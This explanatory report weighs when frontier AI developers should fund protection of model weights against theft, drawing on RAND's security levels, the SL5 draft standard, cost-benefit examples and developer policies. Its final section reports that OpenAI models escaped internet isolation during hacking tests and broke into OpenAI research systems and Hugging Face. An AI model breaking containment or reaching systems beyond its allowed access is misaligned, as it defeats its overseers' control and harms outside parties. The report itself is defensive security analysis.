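# When and how much to spend on protecting frontier AI model weights from theft

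## Model weights, thieves and security levels

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns during training. They encode all of its capabilities, and the developer stores them as files. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Anyone who copied the files could run the model without the company's consent. Protecting weights from theft involves software security, guards at data centres, checks on staff and suppliers, and limits on who can access the files.

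Specialists disagree about how early to pay for that protection and how much to spend. Some want developers to start on the strongest measures years ahead, because a few take that long to build. Others would raise security as models become more dangerous and attackers show what they can do. A developer can also spend in proportion to the chance of a theft and the damage it would do. Whichever approach it takes, it has to specify which attackers it wants to stop, since measures that stop a criminal gang may barely slow a foreign intelligence service.

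### What a thief gains

A frontier model, one that matches or beats the best of its time, costs a lot to make and little to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Reproducing either one would also require the training data and engineering improvements that went into it.

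Someone who steals the weights does not have to train the model. The thief still needs computers to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because an engineer can remember it and an attacker may be able to infer it from the files.

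A developer cannot get a stolen copy of its model back. When a customer misuses a model through the developer's own service, the developer can read the traffic, refuse requests or close the account. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and the holder can make further copies. Once the files are public, guarding the originals has no value. Security that a developer buys after a theft can only protect its next model.

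The size of frontier weights helps the defender. They run to terabytes, so moving them takes time and leaves traces, and a developer can set an outbound limit, a cap on how much data may leave the systems that hold them. But the developer cannot keep the weights offline, because paying customers need the model at all hours. It has to protect them during training, research, internal use and public service, and on the premises of any customer that hosts the model.

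### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier developers. They compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as unpatched software and stolen passwords. Others involve compromised suppliers, bribed or planted employees, physical break-ins, or even a military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors against real systems of some kind.

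The breadth of the list affects the budget because protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another. A developer with excellent software security may still have its model stolen through a forgotten copy on a weaker server.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and asked the experts how likely a single operation from each class would be to succeed at each kind of attack on an average technology company with basic security. According to RAND's announcement of the study, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state would have more than 80 per cent. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for everyone below the level of a capable state group, so a developer needs to pay for defences against those eight only if it is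 worried about states.

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5:

| Level | What it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks sprayed at everyone with no particular target |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
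| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

SL4 and SL5 differ in the attackers' effort as well as their skill. For SL4, RAND considers operations that a leading institution can run more than 100 times a year, and for SL5, the handful that the strongest states make their top priorities. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. The number of independent security layers required rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach with the products then available, and thought a developer would probably need help from the national security community to get there.

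These gradings are based on expert judgement, not measurement. RAND describes its scores as a rough centre of opinion. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states. Some thought that SL3's measures would hold off every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. On either view, the extra money spent on reaching SL5 would be wasted. RAND's benchmarks sit between these positions, and RAND says explicitly that the scale does not tell a developer which level it ought to reach.

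### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah, and neither company immediately answered its questions. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* cites two former officials who spoke on the record. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied the companies' practices, said that neither was fully at SL3, and that SL3 was well short of what defending against an attacker like China would require. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and should be required to. Anthropic answered that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights.

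A grade of "just below SL3" is imprecise. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the SL3 benchmark should require slightly more or slightly less, so a different assessor could find that the same company meets SL3. The company would still fall short of SL4, the level that matters for state attackers.

Anthropic's own account is better evidence, because a company has little reason to understate its security. It appears in an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic designed its current protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. The protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that string together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet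 stop such attackers. It is in a position to know this about its own systems, but is presumably making an educated guess about its competitors'.

Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, after its own scale of "AI Safety Levels", and it is easily confused with RAND's SL3. Both cover much the same outside attackers, but SL3 also covers insiders, while ASL-3 excludes sufficiently sophisticated ones. A company with that exclusion would be at about the level where the Financial Times' sources put it.

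The appendix also lists ten controls, including outbound limits, approval by two people before anyone gains access to the weights, physical security keys, and hourly re-authentication for the most privileged accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six, so outsiders know what the company has installed but not how well it works.

Nor does Anthropic expect the job to get easier. ai.rud.is gives three reasons from the report:

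- New computing capacity keeps arriving from providers whose own security is uneven.
- Models are improving faster than defences are maturing, which helps capable attackers.
- As developers close the other routes to a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

A competitor can get part of a model's value through distillation, which means collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic now tries to disrupt this, for instance by rewriting some of the text its newest model produces between steps of a task. It is also tightening checks on who its customers are. These measures make distillation harder, and so make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. A developer that spends on preventing distillation may therefore have to spend on protecting its weights too.

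The models' abilities add to the incentive to steal them. According to Gupta, shortly before the Financial Times report, US officials had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some encryption standards. The officials did not regard the danger as immediate or widespread, but an intelligence service would have an obvious use for a model that can do this.

Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring people from American intelligence. Experience with state attackers is one of the things RAND asks of a security team at SL4, and a developer can hire people who have it faster than it can rebuild a data centre.

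### The record of theft

There is very little evidence on weight theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed public case as of December 2025, and the press accounts of the Financial Times report a year later mention none. RAND counts one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both were leaks rather than covert operations by a state. In the best-known case of AI espionage by an employee, an engineer at Google took trade secrets about chips and data-centre software, not weights.

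The nearest thing to a theft in 2026 shows why unauthorized access to a model is much less serious than the loss of its weights. In April, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets its holder send queries to a model. They used it to query models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights, so revoking access ended the episode. With a copy of the weights, the contractors could have kept using the model indefinitely. Less reassuringly, Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip.

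The absence of publicly known thefts is some evidence that criminals and pranksters have not stolen frontier model weights, since they tend to sell or publish what they steal. It is much weaker evidence about states. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had copied a frontier model would also have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. The record is therefore compatible with either no state thefts or a few, and a developer cannot infer the probability of a state theft from it.

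### What protection costs, and what it is worth

Security has three costs, but only one is direct spending, which covers hardware, software, guards, outside testers and salaries. RAND's benchmarks list security measures without prices, though the researchers say cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next.

Security overhead is the compute, staff time and research speed that a developer loses because of its security measures. Researchers work more slowly when they need a colleague's approval to open a file or cannot connect a debugging tool to an isolated network. RAND warns that SL4 requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than lower levels do, and Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow the improvement of models. The size of the loss is an open question. Some of RAND's experts wanted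 to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others called this unnecessary or unworkable. The experts also argued heatedly over outbound limits, which some thought extremely useful and almost no burden, and others thought ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

If a developer holds back a training run or a release until a protection is ready, its revenue comes later and a competitor may release first. The length of the delay depends on the protection. RAND named seven priorities in its announcement, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, and judged each feasible within a year. Some of the work for SL5, however, may take several years.

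To weigh these costs against the benefit, a developer needs the expected loss, which is the probability of theft multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose, for illustration, that the theft of a model would cost its developer $10 billion and that the chance of theft over the coming year is 2 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million. Security measures that cut the chance to 1 per cent reduce the expected loss to $100 million, so they are worth up to $100 million a year to the developer.

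Now suppose that the package costs $30 million in purchases and staff, $40 million in security overhead and $50 million in delay. The full cost is $120 million, and buying the package would leave the developer $20 million worse off, even though it would be a bargain if the $30 million in purchases and staff were the only cost.

That conclusion depends on the 2 per cent chance of theft. If the chance were 4 per cent and the package still halved it, the expected saving would be $200 million and the developer should buy the package at once. The $10 billion figure is also open to question because it counts only the developer's own losses, while RAND's case for protecting weights rests partly on the harm a stolen model could do to others.

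## The case for building security years ahead

A protection may take years to work after a developer decides to buy it. This lead time is short for a change to software settings and long for a shielded data centre or a new kind of chip. If the lead time is longer than the warning a developer gets, the developer has to start work before it knows whether it will need the protection. Advocates of building years ahead think developers are already in this position with SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale.

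The argument in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) depends on developers getting little warning. The paper plans for a company close to automating its own AI research, because a state would badly want a model that could do this. It cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive in January 2026 that AI might be only a year or two from building its next generation by itself. Both companies have an interest in making automation sound close, and the dates may slip. But a later date would give developers no more warning if the last steps still came quickly. A developer that needed three years to build its security would have had to foresee in 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, the encryption-breaking software of December 2026.

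Security has moved more slowly. Thiergart (2025) estimated in a May talk, *Security*, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. A year and a half later, the Financial Times' sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 at most. Neither assessment is an audit, but together they give no sign of fast progress, and SL5 is two levels above SL3. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers on their current course will probably not reach SL5 before AI automates their research.

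### A standard for the slow parts

The institute, an American non-profit, hosts the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart leads with the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. Since March 2025 the task force has brought together about 100 security specialists from frontier developers, government and data-centre operators. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to (three to six months, according to the institute's own page). A developer in that position has readiness, meaning it has done the slow preparation and needs only months to complete the rest.

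The SL5 Task Force (2026) published version 0.1 of its draft standard in March 2026 and updated the text on 4 June without changing the version number. The draft covers only measures with long lead times and leaves most other SL5 controls for later versions. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to the US government's main catalogue of security controls, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what is new.

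The defenses are meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The developer would put its most important models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would sit in still more isolated zones, called Weight Enclaves, that run only approved code and strictly limit outbound data. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility.

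Paying customers could not reach a model on such a network. The draft covers training and internal use, and assumes that the most valuable models will produce their value by doing research for their developer. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models at all under SL5. A company that expects to make its money by selling access to its best model would therefore be preparing for security it could not use for that model without changing its business.

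### Buildings, chips and staff

The draft starts with buildings because builders have to install much of the protection during construction. It borrows from the American government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling have to form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them and no wireless devices inside. Shielding keeps electronic signals from leaking out. The same rules apply to any office where staff can access the network, so researchers who want to keep working in San Francisco would need a room like this there.

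A developer worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys can follow fewer of these rules than one that also fears sabotage or theft of research ideas. It has to decide which threats to defend against before it builds, and changing that decision later is expensive.

Accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, are even harder to change late. SL5 requires chips that can prove their identity, run only approved code, resist tampering and hide the weights from the computer that houses the chips. Designers must include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say that such features take years to develop, and that customers cannot influence a manufacturer's plans after the fact. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and Nvidia's security claims for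 them do not cover physical attacks.

A developer might save time by restricting its chips to a small set of programs that it has checked for leaks, both individually and in combination. It would not need the manufacturer's help, though its engineers would have a harder job. If this works for training as well as for running models, which nobody has yet established, the lead time for chips could be much shorter than the draft implies.

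Staff are on the list because vetting them takes time. The draft sorts employees into five tiers by access. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. They would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, be interviewed, and repeat the screening every 13 months. A company has to build a department to do all this and find out how much employee monitoring is legal in states such as California and Illinois.

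A developer could not simply use government clearances to vet its staff. Thiergart said in 2025 that clearances are too slow for the industry and that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against the most capable states. If it cannot, developers will need the government's help and possibly a new law, and they cannot predict when a law would pass.

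The supply chain adds delays that a developer can do little about. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, listed stronger supply-chain controls as one remedy, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). But Chinese factories make many important data-centre components, and TIME reports that buyers already wait several years for some of them.

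Thiergart and colleagues emphasize lead times but do not estimate how many months any of them would last or what the work would cost. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. A developer drawing up a budget needs separate figures for the building, the chips and the vetting, because the slowest of the three determines when the security is ready.

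### Whether a data centre can be retrofitted

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, takes the bleakest view of starting late. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), draws on a year's work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including data-centre executives and former government hackers. It concludes that security "can't be bolted on later" because essential infrastructure takes years to arrive and nobody can rework a chip design overnight. Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" that their owners could not upgrade to the necessary level. OpenAI said the firm's separate claims about holes in its security appeared outdated. That may be so, but software flaws are far easier to fix than flaws in a data centre's construction.

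Gladstone redacted parts of the public version, so outsiders cannot check all of its evidence. Others with similar concerns make a weaker claim. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers cannot retrofit SL5's slow parts on short notice, but that leaves open whether two or three years would be enough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo wants the government to study which existing sites it could convert, which would be pointless if conversion were already known to be impossible.

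Calling most sites "stranded" also overstates the problem, because the draft standard applies only to models that a developer designates as needing SL5. An ordinary data centre that failed the test could still run older models and serve customers. Failure would be a problem if the site were the only one large enough to train the next model, so there is good reason to assess the biggest sites first.

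### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo is the first author of the RAND study that defined SL5. He thinks that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting US AI systems against hostile states, the United States would still be years from being able to do it. He wants the country to develop the tools for SL5 and decide later which to deploy. He thinks this need not slow AI development, because tools that haven't been deployed don't hinder researchers.

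Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate the work across the defence, intelligence, energy and commerce agencies. They would help developers audit their code, pay for research into tamper-resistant chips, and design a screening process for staff, which has a legal precedent in the nuclear industry. Government teams would also stage mock attacks every quarter. He wants the government involved partly because a company bears only some of the harm from a theft.

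He suggests building in stages. After the feasibility study, the government would fund small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. These would expose design faults and give staff practice before anyone committed to full-scale construction, which he expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. A pilot could also serve as an emergency shelter for a model whose importance becomes clear only after training. The shelter seems the best idea in the proposal, because it would be far smaller than a site that can train the model's successor and would protect the weights during the years it takes to build the larger site.

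Some of this has begun. MATS, a research training programme in which Thiergart is a mentor, says her team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. *After Mythos*, a policy paper from the American think tank IAPS, calls for a small pilot to find out what advanced security would cost and whether it is feasible.

### What a head start is worth

The hypothetical developer described earlier would lose $10 billion if someone stole its model. Suppose it needs 36 months to reach SL5 without preparation but only 6 with it, and that the chance of theft is 2 per cent a month while it is exposed. These figures are illustrative, although the six months matches the task force's target.

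The developer has a 98 per cent chance of getting through any one month without a theft. Its chance of getting through *n* months is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of theft is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

- Unprepared: 1 − 0.98³⁶ = 51.7 per cent
- Prepared: 1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4 per cent

If the developer eventually needs SL5, preparation cuts the chance of a $10 billion theft loss by 40.3 percentage points, which is worth about $4 billion. If there is a 30 per cent chance of needing SL5, preparation is worth 0.30 × 0.403 × $10 billion, or about $1.2 billion. The full cost of preparing should not exceed this.

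The monthly rate is much harsher than the 2 per cent a year in the earlier example. It works out at about 22 per cent a year, and describes a developer that a leading state has decided to rob. The value of preparing changes a great deal with this and the other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Value of preparing |
|---|---|
| No change | $1.21 billion |
| An unprepared developer needs 60 months | $1.76 billion |
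| The developer gets 12 months' warning before it is exposed | $1.15 billion |
| The developer gets 30 months' warning | $0.34 billion |
| SL5 only halves the monthly chance of theft | $0.52 billion |
| The chance of ever needing SL5 is 10 per cent | $0.40 billion |
| The chance of theft while exposed is 2 per cent a year | $0.15 billion |

A year's warning does little to reduce the value of preparation. The prepared developer finishes its last six months of work in time and is never exposed, while the unprepared one is still exposed for two years. Preparation loses most of its value only when the warning is nearly as long as the lead time. The chance of theft matters more. If it is 2 per cent a year, the developer should spend no more than $150 million on preparation.

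Starting late is still worthwhile. In 2025 Thiergart thought the effort was "probably about three years late" but could still succeed. If the hypothetical developer has done 12 months of the slow work when the need arises, it has 24 months to go, and the chance that its weights are stolen before it finishes is 38 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if it had done none.

An unprepared developer facing a 52 per cent chance of losing $10 billion would probably not carry on as normal for three years, though the example assumes it would. It might postpone training the model or run it on a small isolated system. If either option cost less than the expected loss from theft, preparation would be worth less than $1.2 billion.

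### What to buy early

In the example, there is a 70 per cent chance that the developer never needs SL5 and gets no benefit from its most specialised preparations. The RAND experts who thought SL3 was enough would put that chance higher.

The standard might also be wrong. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how much shielding the racks require. They do not know whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by the most capable states. If they cannot, a developer might have to move training that it now spreads across several sites to a single site. They also ask whether it means anything for a company to certify its own facility. A developer that started building today would have to guess at the answers, and could build an expensive facility that fails the final version of the standard.

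Hardware loses value while it sits unused. Accelerators bought in 2027 for a facility that opens in 2029 would be two years old on opening day. Nevo suggests that the government might keep a reserve of critical AI components, like America's petroleum reserve. That could work for transformers and generators, which change slowly, but it makes less sense for accelerators because the next generation will soon outperform the stored ones.

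The usual reply to these objections is that readiness costs much less than full deployment. This is true of chip design if the developer spends its money on influencing the design rather than stockpiling chips. Telling a manufacturer what SL5 requires, and writing those requirements into purchase contracts, mostly takes engineers' and lawyers' time. A manufacturer that has added a security feature to one generation of chips can carry it into the next, so the work need not become outdated as quickly as the chips. However, the manufacturer may charge for the feature or refuse to add it.

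The same is true of software. Auditing code and removing weak components immediately make attacks harder for criminals, so the spending is useful even if no state ever attacks. Pilot sites are cheap compared with a full data centre, and they may settle some of the standard's open questions before anyone has to make investments that depend on the answers.

A developer can limit the cost of vetting by setting up the department and screening a core group without making everyone work in pairs. But screening expires and people leave, so the developer has to keep paying for as long as it wants to stay ready.

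The reply fails for buildings, because switching on SL5 within six months requires a finished facility that is already shielded and large enough for the model. A developer can postpone the security overhead by leaving the strict working rules off until it needs them, but it has to pay for construction in full at the start. If a data centre that the developer would build anyway costs $20 billion, the $1.2 billion from the example would cover an extra construction cost of 6 per cent. Above that, the developer would lose money by building the whole site to SL5 in advance. Nobody has published an estimate of the actual extra cost.

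A developer has cheaper options than building a whole site to the full security specification. It can pick sites with room for a guarded perimeter and lay them out so that one section could be sealed off later. It can also build that section to the full specification now, making it large enough to hold its most valuable model but not to train the next one. A developer spending its own money would have trouble justifying more until a pilot has shown how much the shielding and isolation cost.

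## The case for raising security as the threat appears

Under adaptive defence, a developer increases protection when a model's capability, an attack or new intelligence shows the need. For example, it may put off construction until a pilot has established the price. Under fixed defence, it chooses and pays for its protection in advance and does not change it in response to attacks. Supporters of adaptive defence can accept that secure buildings and chips take years, but they treat those as exceptions. They think that for most other protections, a developer gets more for its money by first finding out where it is weak.

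RAND listed 38 attack vectors for stealing model weights, and the sparse record of theft gives a developer little idea which one a thief would choose. If the developer spends its budget on shielded rooms and a spy then bribes an administrator, the spending will not have prevented the theft.

Waiting may also make protection cheaper. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it expected AI models to drive most security work soon. A developer that pays engineers to audit code by hand today may be able to have a model do the same work for much less in a year or two. Attackers will have capable models too, so the saving is not certain. A more certain benefit of waiting is that the developer avoids security overhead on models that no serious attacker wants.

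### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010) turned this reasoning into a formal model in *The Iterated Weakest Link*. A defender owns an asset that an attacker can reach in *n* ways, and can buy one defence against each. The defender knows what each defence costs but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The true cost differs from the estimate by a random error, whose typical size, σ, measures the defender's uncertainty. If σ is zero, the defender ranks the attacks correctly from cheapest to most expensive. As σ grows, the ranking becomes less reliable, and an attack that the defender ranked fourth may cost less than the one it ranked third.

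The attacker knows the true costs. In each round it looks for the weakest link, the cheapest threat the defender has left open, and exploits it if that is profitable. Böhme and Moore's "static" defender buys its defences once, while their "dynamic" defender can see which way the attack came and block that route before the next round.

Böhme and Moore ran the model with 25 threats and an asset worth $1 million that returns 5 per cent. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. They set the expected cost of the cheapest attack at $15,000, the next at $16,000, and so on. The best strategies were:

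| Uncertainty (σ) | Fixed: defences bought | Fixed: rounds with an attack | Adaptive: defences bought at the start | Adaptive: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, both defenders block the eleven threats that cost the attacker $25,000 or less. The twelfth would cost $26,000, so the attacker gives up if its gain equals the defender's loss. With a little uncertainty, the fixed defender buys one more defence in case its ranking of the threats is wrong, while the adaptive defender buys two fewer than before and waits. The adaptive defender suffers more attacks but earns a 52.8 per cent return on its security spending, compared with 31.2 per cent for the fixed defender.

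At higher uncertainty the fixed defender buys no defences, because it doesn't know which would help and can choose only once, while the adaptive defender still buys seven. Even at the highest uncertainty, the adaptive defender starts with three. The chance to adjust later makes the defender spend more here, although people sometimes cite the model as a reason to spend less on security.

British banks' experience with card fraud fits the pattern. When the banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as they had predicted, but fraudsters moved to cash machines abroad and to purchases made without the card faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then introduced devices that check the PIN for online payments.

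Low initial spending is rational in the model under certain conditions:

- The defender is unsure which attack is cheapest. If it knew, it would buy the right defences immediately.
- It can add a defence before the attacker returns.
- An attack reveals the route that the attacker used.
- No single attack does much damage. The $25,000 loss is 2.5 per cent of the asset's value and half of what the asset earns in a round.

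Böhme and Moore also tested defences that require a large upfront investment. At moderate uncertainty, the adaptive defender bought more protection at the start when facing this requirement. This result somewhat supports treating a data centre differently from a software setting.

### Three possible weak points

Suppose the developer that would lose $10 billion if someone stole its model has three routes a thief could use: staff accounts, a supplier and the data centre itself. Only one route is weak enough to be worth the thief's effort, and the developer thinks each is equally likely to be that one. Closing a route completely costs $90 million. These figures are illustrative.

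Under fixed defence, the developer spends $270 million protecting all three routes, including $180 million on routes that nobody would have used. If it protected only one, it would pick the wrong one two times out of three.

Under adaptive defence, the developer waits to see which route a thief uses before paying to protect it. Suppose a thief gets in, but the developer catches the intrusion before any weights leave and spends $25 million on investigation and repairs. Protecting that route then costs another $90 million. The total is $115 million, less than half the cost of fixed defence.

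The advantage depends on how many routes are weak and how quickly the developer can close them:

| Case | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| One weak route | $270 million | $115 million |
| Two weak routes | $270 million | $230 million |
| Three weak routes | $270 million | $345 million |
| One weak route, an attack every month, six months to close it | $270 million | $240 million |
| One weak route, an attack every month, twelve months to close it | $270 million | $390 million |

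If the developer already suspects that every route is weak, waiting only adds the cost of three intrusions to what it will have to spend anyway. Lead time matters too, because intrusions can add to the cost while the developer works on its defences. At $25 million per intrusion, it can afford seven monthly attacks before fixed defence becomes cheaper. It could reduce the number of intrusions by shutting down the affected systems while it fixes them, but that would delay its work.

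In every row the developer catches the thief before the weights leave.

### Capability as the trigger

Frontier developers can adapt their security without waiting for an attack by deciding in advance what level of protection a model with a certain ability will get. Anthropic calls these decisions "if-then" commitments, and gives protection against weight theft as an example of a measure that a more capable model should trigger.

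Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's security levels.

| Developer | Capability | Security response |
|---|---|---|
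| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Company plan: at least ASL-3. Industry: precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Anthropic | Standing in for the rare experts who could develop new types | Company plan: at least ASL-3, applied to more uses. Industry: roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic | Automating AI research, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Company plan: ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work. Industry: roughly SL4 |
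| OpenAI | High | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Coming close to automating AI research | Roughly SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Doing AI research with almost no human involvement | Roughly SL4 |

None of the three has promised SL5 at any threshold. OpenAI's entries are the hardest to compare because it does not use RAND's scale. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology or chemistry triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical rating.

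Anthropic and Google DeepMind both make the stronger measures conditional on what their competitors do. Google DeepMind describes its levels as recommendations to the industry, and its own adoption may depend on whether others follow. Anthropic says it cannot commit to SL4 on its own, because if one company paused to build security while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. But it promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. A developer in a close race could therefore cross a threshold that calls for SL4 and stay at ASL-3 without breaking its policy.

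The policy also bases the required level of security on who might try to steal the weights. Anthropic wants security that can withstand the strongest plausible attackers, excluding any that have joined a credible safety regime. If the leading states joined one, the remaining threat would be smaller and a developer could spend less. No such regime exists, so the exclusion does not currently reduce the spending required.

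Earlier editions of the policy listed the controls for each safety level. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models and prefers to specify which attackers a developer must argue it can stop. Supporters of adaptive defence would agree, since a list written two years early will include some measures that turn out not to matter. But a developer cannot order chips or begin construction without a specification.

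### What Anthropic did for ASL-3

ASL-3 is the clearest case of a capability trigger leading to better protection for weights. Anthropic activated it in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) still has on its policy page the non-binding plan for the standard that it published in October 2024. The plan covers 17 areas of security, among them:

- temporary access to weights, which a person gets only with a hardware key, a stated reason and an employee's approval;
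- research tools that let staff work without touching the weights directly;
- staff computers that run only approved software;
- decoys, including fake model weights, to expose intruders;
- sweeps of offices for listening devices.

Anthropic had many of these measures in place when it published the plan, so the seven months to activation were enough to finish the work but may not have been enough to do all of it. Anthropic also went beyond the plan at some point, because the ten controls in its August 2026 risk report include outbound limits, which the plan does not mention.

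The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 required the company to have ASL-3 safeguards in place before deploying or even storing a model that needed them, with a separate provision for cases where it could not implement them at once. This rule is sensible for weights, because a thief can copy a model before it is released.

On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the standard covers, excluding all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they would be more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights anyway.

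That may be right about weapons, but it is a poor guide to the developer's own loss, because a single employee could copy the weights and sell them to a competitor. The episode also shows a weakness in voluntary triggers, since the company that has to meet the standard can change it when the deadline arrives.

### How much a developer can do in a year

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, offers the best support for the claim that developers can introduce most protections quickly. It contains 262 security controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from the same US government catalogue that the SL5 Task Force used, and designed them so that a developer can introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

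If that estimate is right, a developer facing criminals and ordinary insiders could wait until a model is worth stealing and still have SL3 in place within the year. But the estimate is a design goal, not a record of how long any company took. OpenAI and Anthropic had at best just reached SL3 in December 2026, 19 months after Thiergart described the industry as working towards it. Both companies may have had other priorities, and RAND's instructions had been out for little more than three months. Still, a developer should be wary of planning on six months when the industry has already taken about three times as long.

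The estimate also covers only SL3, so a developer worried about a leading state cannot assume it could reach SL4 as quickly.

### The emergency measures of August 2026

Developers can move much faster than RAND's timetable when they have to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several of the company's models got around their isolation from the internet in July, during internal tests of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

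OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution "fairly quickly" and reviewed the remaining work case by case. Over the following weeks, it began to isolate risky workloads more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut permanent access privileges, and rearranged its networks so that one compromised system would not be enough to reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

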